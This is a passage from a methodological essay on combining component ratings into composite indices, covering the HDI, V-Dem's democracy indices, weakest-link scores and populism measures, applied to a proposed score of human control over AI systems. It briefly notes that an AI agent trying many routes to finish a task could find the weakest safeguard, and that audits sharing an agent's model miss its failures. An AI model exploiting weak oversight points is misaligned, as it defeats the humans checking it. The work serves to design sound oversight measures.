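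Fourati supports his measure by noting that versions of GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, which is closer to GPT-5's 24 than to its 58. GPT-4's 7 is similarly close to its 6% on another hard benchmark. This is weak evidence, because a benchmark's percentages depend on how hard its designers made the questions, and two models are too few to show a pattern. A better argument for his measure is that the whole set of scores shows how heavily a model relies on compensation. GPT-5 loses only 8 points as the exponent falls from 1 to 0.5, then 34 more as it falls to 0, which shows that at least one of its component scores is at or near zero.

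Whether a zero on one rating should make the total zero depends on what zero means on that scale. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) combines ten ratings of an AI system's autonomy with a weighted geometric mean, to penalize systems with uneven ratings. By default, zero on each scale is the level of a strong baseline, such as a well-tuned single language model. A system that only equalled the baseline on planning would get a zero there despite planning fairly well, and an unadjusted geometric mean would then make its total zero too.

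### The Human Development Index

The longest-running test of a geometric mean is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. It combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person. UNDP first puts each of them on a scale from 0 to 1 between a fixed minimum and maximum, using the logarithm of income because an extra dollar matters less to the rich. Until 2010 it averaged the three results. Since then it has used the geometric mean:

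HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give Benin as an example. Its ratings are 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income, so its HDI, which is their geometric mean, is 0.515. Their arithmetic mean is 0.525. The difference is small because Benin's ratings are fairly even, but it is much larger than the 0.001 by which the global HDI rose in 2025, according to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026).

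For the education rating, UNDP takes a plain average, rather than a geometric mean, of the years of schooling adults have had and the years today's children can expect. UNDP chose the plain average because many developing countries have poorly schooled adults but are keen to get every child into school. The 2010 version used a geometric mean here too. That method would cut Benin's education rating from 0.396 to about 0.35 by counting the schooling its adults missed decades ago more heavily against it.

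Klugman and Kovacevic (2011), in *Measuring Wellbeing*, explain the 2010 change on behalf of the office that produces the index. They argue that people can partly make up for a deprivation in one area with an advantage in another. For example, someone whose disability makes communication difficult can get further with education or money. But education is of little use to a starving person. Klugman and Kovacevic therefore wanted a rule between full compensation and none.

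Many exponents would meet that description. The exponent 0 was chosen because only the geometric mean gives rankings that don't depend on the units of each component. Doubling every country's education rating, for example, raises every geometric mean by 26% and leaves the order unchanged. Munda and Nardo showed that rankings based on weighted sums can change when the units do.

Multiplying a component by a constant doesn't change rankings under a geometric mean, but moving the component's minimum can. Klugman and Kovacevic acknowledge that the minimum matters a great deal under the new formula, and they treat it as the level below which a society could not survive. The fiercest dispute about the new index depended on the choice of minimum.

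### What is a year of life worth?

An index that combines income and life expectancy implies a price for a year of life, which is the extra income that would keep the score constant if life expectancy fell by one year. Ravallion calculated this price for each country in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011). It was $0.51 per person per year in Zimbabwe, $5.51 in Liberia, and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest price was over 17,000 times the lowest, although average income in the richest country was only 460 times that in the poorest. Ravallion also found that the index's switch to the geometric mean had lowered the price in all but eight of 169 countries.

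The Zimbabwean figure follows from the country's income and life expectancy. Income was $176 per person, just above the index's minimum of $163, so the income rating was only about 0.01. Life expectancy was about 47, or 27 years above the minimum of 20, so losing one year cuts the health rating by 3.7%. Under the geometric mean, a 3.7% rise in the income rating makes up for that loss. Because the income rating is so close to zero, about 50 cents of extra income per person is enough.

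With the same minimums and maximums, the average would put the implied price of life at about 10% of income in every country, or $18 in Zimbabwe. The geometric mean also gives roughly 10% in rich countries, so the change of rule hardly affected the price there, but it cut the price by about 97% in Zimbabwe, the poorest country.

Zimbabwe could thus have raised its HDI with a policy that shortened lives by a year and brought in 52 cents per person, while helping people live longer would hardly have raised it. In *Recasting Human Development Measures*, Anand (2018) repeats Ravallion's calculation that Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years just to match the HDI of the next-lowest country, the Democratic Republic of Congo.

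Francisco Rodríguez, then head of research at the UNDP office, replied to the critics in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. He argued that the HDI measures capabilities, meaning people's opportunities to lead lives they value, so its trade-offs show how much income and health each contribute to those opportunities, not what a year of life is worth. In his view, income contributes a great deal where people lack food and shelter and very little where they are rich, so the trade-offs are bound to differ enormously between poor and rich countries.

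He also defended imperfect substitution in general, arguing that if an HIV epidemic devastates a country's health, the country should give health higher priority than before. The old average couldn't reflect that change, because a year of life expectancy always added the same amount to the score.

Rodríguez is right about the epidemic, but the geometric mean also produced the Zimbabwean result by giving priority to the lowest rating, which in Zimbabwe was income. His capabilities argument also implies that a country that gave up a year of life expectancy for 52 cents per person would have expanded its people's opportunities, which is hard to believe.

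In a rejoinder, *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), Ravallion pointed out that anyone who cares how far components substitute for one another must also care about the trade-offs, since substitution is a matter of trade-offs. He agreed that the old index allowed too much compensation, but thought UNDP could have fixed this in a less objectionable way. He preferred an index by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which applies diminishing returns to each component separately and then averages the results. If the diminishing returns come from raising each rating to a power between 0 and 1, this index ranks countries exactly as the power mean with that exponent does. Ravallion's proposal can therefore be read as a smaller step away from the average than the geometric mean, although he also dropped the special treatment of income.

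*The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI, but the HDI produces more sensible rankings.

The effect on overall results was small. Rodríguez calculated that sub-Saharan Africa's HDI was 62.3% of the world figure under the new rule and would have been 64.1% under the old one. This answers the complaint that the formula made Africa look much worse, but not the complaint about trade-offs. A government using the index to judge a policy needs the trade-off to be right for its own country, which a regional average can't show.

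The price was this low largely because the minimum was set at $163. If the minimum had been $100 and nothing else had changed, a year of life in Zimbabwe would have been priced at about $3.70, roughly seven times as much. A control index would have the same problem when a component is close to the zero point of its scale. If a system scored 0.9 for oversight capacity and 0.01 for contestability, raising contestability to 0.02 would make up for halving oversight capacity to 0.45. An agency could then keep its score after dismissing half its reviewers by opening a complaints mailbox that it rarely checks.

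Anand objects that, under the geometric mean, an extra year of life adds less to the index in a country with low income or little schooling. He considers this contrary to the purpose of a human development index, which he thinks should count a year of life equally in every country, and he recommends returning to the arithmetic mean.

Anand also disputes UNDP's claim that the geometric mean reflects changes in every component. Take a country with ratings of 0.5, 0.4 and 0. If the first rises to 0.8, the average rises from 0.3 to 0.4, but the geometric mean stays at zero. To avoid such cases in its Gender Inequality Index, UNDP recorded countries with no women in parliament as having 0.1%. Anand asks why it chose 0.1% and not 0.01%. The same question applies to Fourati's 0.000001.

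### Multiplying rights by the rule of law

Democracy researchers have disputed whether two components should interact at all. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel proposed a measure of "effective democracy" that multiplies a country's Freedom House ratings by a measure of how honest its officials are. Later versions used the rule of law instead of honesty. They reasoned that rights on paper mean little if officials ignore them, so a country with 0.9 for rights and 0.4 for the rule of law should get 0.36.

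Critics, among them the political scientist Carl Henrik Knutsen, questioned whether the result still measured democracy, since a country can have clean and lawful administration without elections. Welzel, Inglehart and their colleague Amy Alexander defended the product, arguing that the rule of law only discounts rights that already exist. A country with no democratic rights gets zero, however well its courts work.

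That defence is correct about the extreme case but not about the cases in between. A product treats its two factors identically, so a country scores 0.45 whether it has 0.9 for rights and 0.5 for the rule of law or the reverse. In the reverse case, efficient courts offset a rights score of only 0.5. If the rule of law should only lower the score for rights, a cap like the one Freedom House puts on its score for elected leaders' power would express the idea better.

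Multiplying ratings can also bias research that uses the score. Richer countries tend to have stronger rule of law, so multiplying a rights score by rule of law makes democracy look more closely tied to wealth than the rights score alone would. This is a serious problem for research on whether wealth leads to democracy.

Researchers can sometimes test whether components interact. Shin (2026), in *Beyond headcount and human capital*, estimates countries' productive capacity in the AI era by multiplying population and human capital by 1 + *A* × *C*, where *A* is a country's opportunity to use AI, measured by digital infrastructure and innovation, and *C* is the quality of its regulation. Including this multiplier raises the explained share of variation in economic output across 144 countries from 84.9% to 88.2%. But the data do not support an interaction, in which AI opportunity would add more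 to output where regulation is better. Shin therefore presents the product *A* × *C* as a planning rule that gives countries less credit for being strong in only one factor, and does not claim that the two factors reinforce each other.

For a control score, the interaction could run in the opposite direction. Suppose reversibility is 0.9 and an agency raises contestability by 0.1. Under the product *o* × *r* × *c*, the score rises by 0.081 if oversight capacity is 0.9 and by 0.009 if it is 0.1. If appeals are instead a second way of finding errors, as in the earlier formula *r* × [1 − (1 − *o*) × (1 − *c*)], the score rises by 0.009 if oversight capacity is 0.9 and by 0.081 if it is 0.1. Appeals then add more when oversight capacity is low because staff have missed more errors for them to find.

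Agencies could check this by introducing the same appeals process in some offices with attentive staff and others with inattentive staff, then counting how many more wrong decisions each office corrects. If the increase is larger in the inattentive offices, multiplying oversight capacity by contestability would give appeals the least credit in the offices where they correct the most errors.

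## V-Dem's formula: half sum, half product

V-Dem both adds and multiplies its ratings, then averages the two results. Its Electoral Democracy Index has five components, based on the work of the political scientist Robert Dahl: elected officials, suffrage, clean elections, freedom of association, and freedom of expression, which includes access to independent sources of information. Each has a rating from 0 to 1. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *Methodology*, the guide to V-Dem's current dataset, give the formula:

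weighted average = (elected officials + suffrage) / 8 + (clean elections + association + expression) / 4

product = elected officials × suffrage × clean elections × association × expression

index = (weighted average + product) / 2

### Why V-Dem does both

The case for multiplying is that each component seems necessary. If officials rig the count, it hardly matters that every adult can vote. The case for adding is that some components can partly make up for others. Coppedge and colleagues note that Swiss women before 1971 couldn't vote but could still protest, join associations and read independent newspapers, freedoms that Italians under Mussolini lacked. They also mention Liechtenstein before 2003, where the executive was unelected but people could organise and speak freely.

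Only the second example supports adding. About half of Swiss adults could vote before 1971, so multiplying the components would give Switzerland a score of about 0.5 if all the others were perfect, far above Fascist Italy's. Multiplying fails to separate free societies from unfree ones only when both score zero on some component, as they might if neither elected its rulers.

*Measuring Electoral Democracy with V-Dem Data* (Teorell, Coppedge and colleagues, 2016) gives a stronger argument. Some dictatorships lift censorship and legalise parties before they hold a first real election. Suppose a regime with no elections raises its ratings for association and expression from 0.1 to 0.6. The product stays at zero, but V-Dem's index rises from 0.025 to 0.15.

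Many communist states let every adult vote in elections that only one party could win. Such a state can get full marks for suffrage and for elected officials, because the elected-officials rating counts even sham elections. Teorell and colleagues call these two components "façade-like" and give each half the weight of the others. A state with full marks on these two and zero elsewhere therefore scores 0.125, rather than the 0.20 it would get under equal weights.

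They also considered using the minimum instead of the product. They accept that the minimum is the strictest reading of a necessary condition, but object that a single component would then determine the whole result.

V-Dem's main evidence for combining the two rules is that each separates countries that the other leaves close together. Among countries whose product is zero, the weighted average reaches 0.77. Among countries with a weighted average above 0.80, the product ranges from 0.18 to 0.94. However, a wide range doesn't show that the distinctions are correct. Much of the second range follows from arithmetic, since a country with 0.80 on all five components has a product of 0.33 and one with 0.95 on all five has a product of 0.77.

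The figure of 0.77 also shows that masking occurs in real data. A zero on clean elections, association or expression would cap the weighted average at 0.75, so the country must have scored zero on elected officials or suffrage, as Liechtenstein might have.

### Testing the rule

| Ratings | Weighted average | Product | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clean elections, full marks elsewhere | 0.750 | 0 | 0.375 |
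| No suffrage, full marks elsewhere | 0.875 | 0 | 0.438 |
| 0.6 on all five | 0.600 | 0.078 | 0.339 |
| 0.9 on all five | 0.900 | 0.590 | 0.745 |

The index ranks a regime with no clean elections above one that is mediocre in every respect. The mediocre regime would have to score about 0.64 on each of the five components to match it, and just over 0.70 to outscore a regime in which nobody can vote.

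The product does prevent such regimes from getting a good score. With a zero on any component, the index is half the weighted average and therefore below 0.5. Coppedge and colleagues treat 0.5 as roughly the point at which a country becomes an electoral democracy in a minimal sense, so a country with no clean elections at all can't reach it. But one with 0.2 for clean elections and full marks elsewhere scores exactly 0.5. (V-Dem also sorts countries into regime types, with separate minimum requirements for elections.)

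The last row of the table shows the usual shrinkage of a raw product. A country with 0.9 on everything has no weak component, yet the formula lowers its score by 0.155. This shrinkage causes the odd ranking, since it cuts the mediocre regime's score from 0.60 to 0.339. If V-Dem replaced the product with a weighted geometric mean, the mediocre regime would score 0.60 and the one without clean elections would stay at 0.375.

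### The Liberal Democracy Index and its exponent

V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index combines the electoral index, *P*, with a liberal component, *L*, which covers individual rights and the limits that courts and parliament place on the executive:

0.25 × *P*^1.585 + 0.25 × *L* + 0.5 × *P*^1.585 × *L*

The sum and the product again get equal weight. Raising *P* to the power 1.585 leaves 0 and 1 unchanged but lowers every value in between, so 0.8 becomes 0.70, 0.5 becomes 0.33 and 0.2 becomes 0.08. Improvements in liberal rights therefore count for less where electoral democracy is weak. Raising *L* by 0.1 adds 0.06 to the index when *P* is 0.8 but only 0.03 when *P* is 0.2. Coppedge and colleagues justify this by arguing that a country should reach a reasonable level of electoral democracy before the liberal component contributes much.

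The exponent comes from a single judgment, that a country with *P* = 0.5 and *L* = 1 should score 0.5. Putting these numbers into the formula gives 0.75 × 0.5^*p* + 0.25 = 0.5, so 0.5^*p* is one third and *p* is about 1.585. If V-Dem had decided that this country should score 0.4, the exponent would have been 2.32, so the three decimal places make the choice look more exact than it is.

Using one index inside another can make masking worse. Suppose the regime without clean elections also has a perfect liberal component. It scores 0.41 on the Liberal Democracy Index, higher than its electoral score of 0.375, although liberal democracy is supposed to require more than electoral democracy. A regime with 0.6 on everything, including the liberal component, scores only 0.25, because the product reduces its electoral score to 0.339 and the exponent then reduces that to 0.18.

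In V-Dem's data, the United States' electoral index fell from 0.84 in 2024 to 0.74 in 2025, and its liberal index fell from 0.75 to 0.57. The formula implies that the liberal component fell from about 0.89 to about 0.74. If only the electoral index had fallen, the liberal index would have dropped to about 0.65, and if only the liberal component had fallen, to about 0.66. The electoral index and the liberal component therefore each account for roughly half of the decline in the liberal index.

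V-Dem warns that the electoral index could fall only a limited amount in 2025, because experts rate elections only when they happen and the score still used ratings of the 2024 elections. A control index would have a similar lag if it kept using an agency's last error-detection test until the next one.

### Different rules at different levels

V-Dem builds its components from more detailed ratings and uses several rules to do so.

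| What V-Dem combines | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ways of electing a president who heads the government | Highest value | Either way is enough |
| Indicators of clean elections, association or expression | Factor analysis | They are symptoms of one underlying trait |
| Equality before the law, judicial limits and legislative limits | Plain average | V-Dem regards them as substitutes |
| The five electoral components | Half weighted average, half product | They are partly necessary and partly substitutable |
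| Electoral index and liberal component | Half sum, half product, with an exponent | Electoral democracy should come first |

The first row works like the rule for substitutes inside a necessary component. Voters can elect a president directly, or they can elect a parliament that chooses the president. V-Dem uses the score of the better route. The second route requires both steps to work, so V-Dem multiplies their scores. Teorell and colleagues give the example of Myanmar, where parliament chose the president but voters elected only 75% of its seats. That route scores 0.75 × 1 = 0.75.

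V-Dem measures clean elections with eight indicators, including ballot fraud, vote buying and the independence of election officials. A statistical model first combines the experts' answers on each indicator. Factor analysis, which estimates an unobserved trait from the way several indicators vary together, then combines the indicators, giving more weight to those that closely follow the others. V-Dem (2026) reports that 30% of the variation in experts' overall judgment of whether an election was free and fair is not shared with the other indicators, compared with 55% for vote buying and 64% for violence by groups outside the government.

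This is sensible if all eight indicators are imperfect signs of the same thing, but risky if one of them is a separate safeguard. Suppose an index builder used factor analysis to combine tests of oversight capacity, and stop buttons sometimes failed in agencies that did well on everything else. The stop-button test would correlate less with the other tests and so get less weight, even though a broken stop button might be the most important problem the tests could detect.

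Averaging at a lower level can also hide a failure before the product is calculated. A country could have a perfect electoral index, full marks for equality before the law and for legislative limits on the executive, and courts that place no limits on the executive. Its liberal component would be 0.67 and its Liberal Democracy Index would be 0.75, the same as the United States had in 2024. Multiplying at the top level doesn't reveal the failed courts, because the formula there uses the average of 0.67 rather than the courts' own score of zero.

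### Objections to the formula

Coppedge and colleagues say they weight the average and the product equally because they have no strong reason to prefer either. But the weights can change the ranking. The regime without clean elections ranks above the one with 0.6 on everything as long as the weighted average makes up more than about 34% of the score. If V-Dem gave the product twice the weight of the average, the regime without clean elections would score 0.250 and the other 0.252.

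Treier and Cinar, in *Rethinking Democratic Indices in the Era of Democratic Erosion*, object that the weights on components are sometimes arbitrary too. They recalculate the electoral index for 2018 using experts' ratings of how important different aspects of democracy are. These ratings are better than arbitrary numbers, but Munda and Nardo showed that a component's importance is not the same as the exchange rate between components.

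The weights also matter less for strong democracies than they seem to. If a country with full marks loses half its rating for clean elections, its index falls by 0.31. If it loses half its rating for suffrage instead, the index falls by 0.28, although suffrage has only half the weight of clean elections. Most of either loss comes from the product, where every component counts equally. Coppedge and colleagues make this point in reply to the suggestion that suffrage deserves more weight.

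Coppedge and colleagues say that different formulas give very similar results because most of the components are strongly correlated. The official index has correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 with several alternatives, including a pure sum and a pure product. But one of those alternatives, which gives the product double weight, reverses the order of the two regimes above.

Teorell and colleagues conclude, more cautiously, that the components diverge somewhat and that the choice of rule therefore matters more. In election years, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression have correlations of 0.76 to 0.92 with each other, but suffrage and elected officials have correlations of only 0.15 to 0.31 with these three and with each other. The correlations are higher across all years partly because V-Dem assigns zeros when a coup or similar event interrupts elections, which lowers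 several components at once.

These results also weaken one of the arguments for the weights. In a factor analysis with a single underlying trait, elected officials and suffrage are about half as closely tied to the trait as the other three components, which matches their half weights. But the single-trait model fits very poorly when the analysis uses only election years.

**The score is hard to interpret.** An index of 0.375 could describe a country with no clean elections and full marks on the other components, or one with about 0.64 on everything. Even the component ratings have no simple meaning, because they come from factor analysis, which produces scores with no natural zero. V-Dem converts these scores to a scale from 0 to 1 using the normal distribution, so a rating of 0.5 for clean elections means roughly the middle of the estimated distribution, not that half the elections or votes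 were clean. This is a weak basis for multiplication, which assumes that zero means the property is absent. V-Dem usually gives a sham election a low rating above zero, and assigns a zero when a coup ends elections.

V-Dem's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises readers to interpret a score only by comparing it with other scores on the same index. That is reasonable for studying trends, but someone deciding whether to approve a system needs to know whether its score is good enough in absolute terms.

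### Letting the data choose, or letting readers choose

Some researchers would prefer to avoid a fixed formula. Wiesner, Bien and Wilson (2024), in *The principal components of electoral regimes*, apply principal component analysis to 24 of the index's indicators. This method finds the combinations of indicators on which countries differ most. *Study of the Diffusion Map method in the context of social science* (2025) suggests a related method that can also find curved patterns, and raises the question of whether one dimension is enough to describe electoral democracy. The weak correlations in election years make this a reasonable question.

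But these methods only describe how countries vary, so they can't establish what democracy requires. If every country in a dataset had universal suffrage, suffrage would explain none of the differences between them, even though it is essential to democracy. The data can show that a single score loses information, but people have to decide which failures should lower that score.

V-Dem's best reply to critics of its formula is that they don't have to accept it, because the project publishes the weighted average and the product as separate indices, along with the five components and the experts' anonymous ratings. Coppedge and colleagues compare the project to a Lego set that researchers can take apart and rebuild.

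Comparing the two halves also lets readers check quickly for failures that the average hides. If a country's five ratings are equal, their product is the average raised to the fifth power. An average of 0.6 and a product of 0.078 fit that pattern. With an average of 0.75, equal ratings would give a product of about 0.24, but a product of zero means at least one component was rated zero. The check doesn't show which one, so readers still need the component ratings.

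### Half and half for a control score

With equal weights, the half-and-half rule gives System A (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) a score of 0.36, System B (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) a score of 0.41 and System C (0.95, 0.95, 0.5) a score of 0.63. The systems rank C, B, A, the same as under the geometric mean. A would overtake B only if the average made up more than about 80% of the score.

Under V-Dem's formula, a system that fails completely on one component can still outrank one that is mediocre on all three. A system with no appeals process and full marks elsewhere scores 0.33, while one with 0.5 on every component scores 0.31. Replacing the product with the geometric mean would correct this, because the first system would stay at 0.33 and the second would rise to 0.50. The formula would still give credit for partial progress, but it would no longer pull down middling scores as the product does.

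They would have more reason to avoid the raw product if they planned to add components. Suppose the pass mark is the score of a system rated 0.8 on every component. With three components, a system with full marks on the other two needs at least 0.48 on its weakest under V-Dem's formula, compared with 0.40 under the average and 0.51 under the geometric mean. With ten components, it needs only 0.01 under V-Dem's formula, compared with 0.11 under the geometric mean. This minimum is so low because the product of ten ratings of 0.8 is just 0.11, which lowers the pass mark to 0.45.

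When V-Dem has indicators of both the law and actual practice, it relies mainly on practice. The same approach would be useful for rating human control over AI. An index that gave rules and practice equal weight would give too much credit to an agency like Poland's employment service, where advisers' power to override the algorithm often existed only on paper.

V-Dem's factor analysis would be harder to copy. Teorell and colleagues estimated clean elections from 3,271 election years and freedom of expression from more than 15,000 country-years. Twenty AI systems would be too few to estimate reliably which tests measure the same thing, so the index's builders would have to decide that themselves and explain their choice.

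## Weakest-link scores: rating a system by its lowest component

The weakest-link rule scores a system by its lowest rating, so it never ranks a system that fails completely on one component above a system that is mediocre on all of them. V-Dem's formula can. Under the weakest-link rule, system A (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) scores 0.1, system B (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) scores 0.6, and system C (0.95, 0.95, 0.5) scores 0.5.

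The name comes from the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, which is true because every link carries the full load. How far the saying applies to human control over an AI system depends on how far that control relies on every one of its components in the same way.

### The argument and its premises

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Mohamed Chahine Ghanem and Baidaa Al-Bander argue for scoring audits of AI agents by their weakest component. They grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three components and take the lowest as the overall grade. Principal independence depends on who appoints, pays and controls the auditor. Substrate independence depends on whether the auditor uses the same AI model and tools as the audited system, since systems that share parts tend to fail together. Evidence independence depends on who could have altered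 the records. For example, an auditor appointed by a regulator gets 3 for principal independence, but if that auditor runs the audited system's model and relies on the system's own account of what it did, the overall grade is 0.

Applied to safeguards in general, the argument is:

1. An adversary or an accident needs only one way through.
2. Success against any one component defeats the whole.
3. Equal ratings on different components mean equal strength.
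4. Therefore, the whole can't give more assurance than its lowest-rated component.

Ghanem and Al-Bander support the second premise for audits by noting that a captured auditor will sign any opinion, an auditor that uses the same model as the audited system will miss what that system missed, and altered records can support any account of events.

If the conclusion is correct, the average and the geometric mean overstate assurance whenever the ratings differ. This follows from a chain of inequalities that Goertz gives his students for comparing two countries' regimes: minimum ≤ geometric mean ≤ average ≤ maximum. But the conclusion sets only an upper limit, so actual assurance can be lower than the lowest rating, just as the chance that all the components work can be.

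**The first premise is more convincing for adversaries than for accidents.** Suppose a building has three doors, and the guards stop 90%, 90% and 10% of the intruders who try them. Intruders who know the building will use the third door, where the guards stop only 10%. If intruders pick a door at random, the guards will stop 63% of them. These figures are System A's minimum and average. When each component guards a separate route, the minimum is therefore the right score if an adversary chooses the route, and the average is right if the route is random. If half the intruders know the building and the rest pick a door at random, the guards will stop about 37%.

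Most errors in a benefits office are accidents, such as a mistyped income figure, and are not aimed at the weakest safeguard. But a fraudster might look for that safeguard, and so might a manager who wants to cut payments and knows that claimants can't appeal. An AI agent that tries many ways to finish a task could also find the weakest safeguard, even if no one intended that.

**The second premise is false when components back each other up.** Goertz discusses Hartzell and Hoddie's research on agreements that end civil wars. Hartzell and Hoddie count how many of four kinds of power an agreement shares (political, territorial, military and economic). They argue that sharing several kinds protects the peace if the parties fail to carry out one provision. Under the minimum, an agreement that shares three kinds fully and the fourth not at all would score 0, the same as one that shares none,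 so counting the provisions is clearly better in this case.

The components of control may also be backups for one another. If appeals are only a second way of finding errors, System A corrects 82% of wrong decisions according to the earlier formula, and a score of 0.1 is far too low.

We can test whether raters accept the second premise by looking at what they do when a component fails. Goertz discusses a definition of civil war with three items: military action inside the country, active participation by the government, and effective resistance by both sides. The definition doesn't explicitly require all three, but he observes that people who collect such data almost always exclude a case that fails one, which makes every item necessary in practice. If raters find that a system has no appeals process and still describe it as under human control, they don't regard contestability as necessary,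 and the minimum misrepresents their view.

Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that their argument assumes the third premise. They give the example of an audit graded 1 for principal independence, 2 for substrate independence and 3 for evidence independence. In their numerical model, the 1 for principal independence corresponds to a 60% chance that the auditors report a fault they have caught, but the 2 for substrate independence corresponds to only a 51% chance that they catch it, so the component with the higher grade is the weaker of the two.

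Changing the scale of one component can also change the ranking. Suppose an index builder rewrites the scoring guide for contestability so that a 0.5 becomes 0.65 and a 0.6 becomes 0.7. System C's minimum rises from 0.5 to 0.65. System B's stays at 0.6 because of its other two ratings, so C overtakes B although neither system has changed. If the builder changed all three scales in the same way, the order would stay the same.

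### Democracy in pairs of states

Weakest-link scores have a precedent in research on war. Political scientists who study why democracies very rarely fight each other need a democracy score for each pair of states, but indices such as Polity score one state at a time. Goertz and the political scientist William Dixon devote a chapter of *Social Science Concepts* to weakest-link measures and to substitutability, meaning whether one component can replace another.

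The weakest-link approach gives each pair the score of its less democratic member. The reasoning is that one state is enough to start a war, so what matters most is how far the less constrained of the two governments can act as it likes. On Polity's scale from −10 to +10, three pairs might look like this:

| Scores of the two states | Average | Minimum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and −10 | 0 | −10 | 20 |
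| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −10 and −10 | −10 | −10 | 0 |

The average gives a full democracy paired with a full autocracy the same score as two mixed regimes. The minimum gives those pairs different scores, but it scores the democracy and autocracy the same as two full autocracies.

The argument fits pairs of states unusually well. Either state can attack, and the third premise, that the scores are comparable, is much more likely to hold because the same coders rate the same property on the same scale for both states. The components of a control score, however, are different properties, so 0.6 for oversight capacity may not represent the same strength as 0.6 for contestability.

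Even for pairs of states, the minimum may leave out how similar the two regimes are. In *An interactive model of democratic peace*, Altman, Rojas-de-Galarreta and Urdinez describe each pair by the average of its members' scores and the difference between them. They argue that similarity between regimes matters as well as institutional constraints. If so, two autocracies might be less likely to fight each other than an autocracy and a democracy, although both pairs have a minimum of −10.

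Researchers can also use the two numbers to test the weakest-link rule, because the minimum equals the average minus half the difference. If only the less democratic state's score matters, widening the difference by two points should affect the risk of war exactly as much as lowering the average by one point. Any other result would mean that the more democratic state's score matters too. With enough data on failures, they could run the same test on any two components of a control score, if the components' scales were comparable.

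### Populist attitudes under the minimum

*When the Whole Is Greater than the Sum of Its Parts* (Wuttke, Schimpf and Schoen, 2020) shows that using the minimum of several ratings instead of their average can overturn a research finding. Scholars of public opinion generally define populist attitudes as a combination of beliefs. In one questionnaire, these are hostility to elites, support for decisions by the people themselves, and the belief that ordinary people share the same values and interests. Yet most researchers average the ratings for these beliefs, so a person with no hostility to elites can get a high populism score by agreeing strongly with everything else.

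Wuttke and colleagues calculated both the average and the minimum for people in several countries, using several questionnaires. The correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.39 in France with one questionnaire to 0.91 in Germany with another. They point out that even a correlation of 0.8, about as strong as the one between arm span and height, is low for two scores that come from the same answers and are supposed to measure the same thing. The scores differed most where the beliefs were only weakly related, because more people combined high ratings on some beliefs with a low rating on another.

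The choice of rule also changed a finding about trust in parliament, government and political parties. People with higher populism scores trusted these institutions less when the score was an average, but there was no meaningful relationship in eight of the nine countries when it was a minimum. Wuttke and colleagues explain that only hostility to elites was consistently linked to distrust, and averaging it with the other beliefs linked the whole populism score to distrust too.

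An average control score could mislead researchers in the same way. If agencies with higher scores made fewer wrong decisions, attentive staff might be the only reason, but it would look as though appeals had helped too.

However, the relationship with trust disappears partly for arithmetical reasons. Under the minimum rule, people's hostility to elites affects their score only if it is their lowest rating, so a relationship that depends on that hostility is likely to weaken. Wuttke and colleagues predicted this before reporting the results. The finding shows that the choice of rule matters, but the case for the minimum still depends on their definition of populism, which treats every belief in the combination as necessary. A later study of how stable these attitudes are, *Neither a trait nor wildly fluctuating*, uses the same definition, which shows that other scholars find it useful but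 doesn't test it independently.

One objection to the minimum is that it discards information about every component except the lowest. Wuttke and colleagues reply that finding the lowest requires considering all the components. This is true but not very convincing, since the score shows only that the others are no lower. Their better reply is that, if every component is necessary, the lowest one determines the whole.

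The researchers also had to make the components comparable. Questions about one belief may be easier to agree with than questions about another. Without an adjustment, the belief whose questions were hardest to agree with would tend to determine people's lowest score. They therefore measured how many standard deviations each answer was from the average answer.

This adjustment can change which component is lowest. Suppose benefit systems have an average reversibility of 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and an average contestability of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A system with 0.9 for reversibility and 0.5 for contestability is 2.5 standard deviations below average on reversibility but half a standard deviation above average on contestability. Its lowest component is contestability on the original scale but reversibility on the adjusted one. Wuttke and colleagues acknowledge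 that relative scores make it harder to compare different times and places. If control declined equally in every system, a score recalculated this way each year would not change.

### What the minimum ignores

Because other improvements would not raise the minimum, the agency behind System A has a strong incentive to create a working appeals process, which is probably what its claimants need most. But the agency could also neglect the other components without lowering its score. If it dismissed most of its reviewers and oversight capacity fell from 0.9 to 0.1, it would still score 0.1. A yearly score meant to detect gradual loss of control would not show this decline.

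Weakest-link scoring also gives many systems the same score. Three components graded from 0 to 3, as in Ghanem and Al-Bander's audits, have 64 possible combinations of grades. The lowest grade is 0 in 37 of these, 1 in 19, 2 in seven and 3 in only one. The share of combinations with a minimum of 0 rises to 76% with five components and 94% with ten. Real systems won't be spread evenly over the combinations, but an index with many components and few grades will usually distinguish poorly between weak systems.

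Index builders can break ties by comparing the second-lowest ratings, and then the third-lowest if those are also equal. System A would then rank above a system with 0.1 on every component. This gives a more detailed ranking, but not a single number that people can plot over time.

The minimum is also very sensitive to which components an index includes. Adding a component can lower the minimum but never raise it, while leaving one out can raise it a great deal. Suppose the agency behind System A withheld its contestability rating and the index builder used the lower of the other two. The score would rise from 0.1 to 0.9, whereas the average would rise from 0.63 to 0.9.

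Goertz identifies a similar problem in Brancati's study of ethnic conflict, which gave each country the highest level of rebellion among its "at-risk" groups. He notes that this assumes groups missing from the data rebelled less than those in it. Taking the lowest available rating similarly assumes that no unrated safeguard is worse.

Finally, a weakest-link score depends on a single rating, so an error in that rating isn't averaged out, and random errors in the component ratings tend to make the minimum too low.

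### Five rules on 64 audits

Ghanem and Al-Bander compared their weakest-link rule with four others. They used a mathematical model rather than data from real audits, and they chose its parameters themselves. The model concerns an AI agent that checks purchase orders, invoices and receipts. For each of the 64 combinations of grades, it gives the chance that an audit finds and reports a fault the agent has missed:

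chance of reporting × chance of catching × evidence gate

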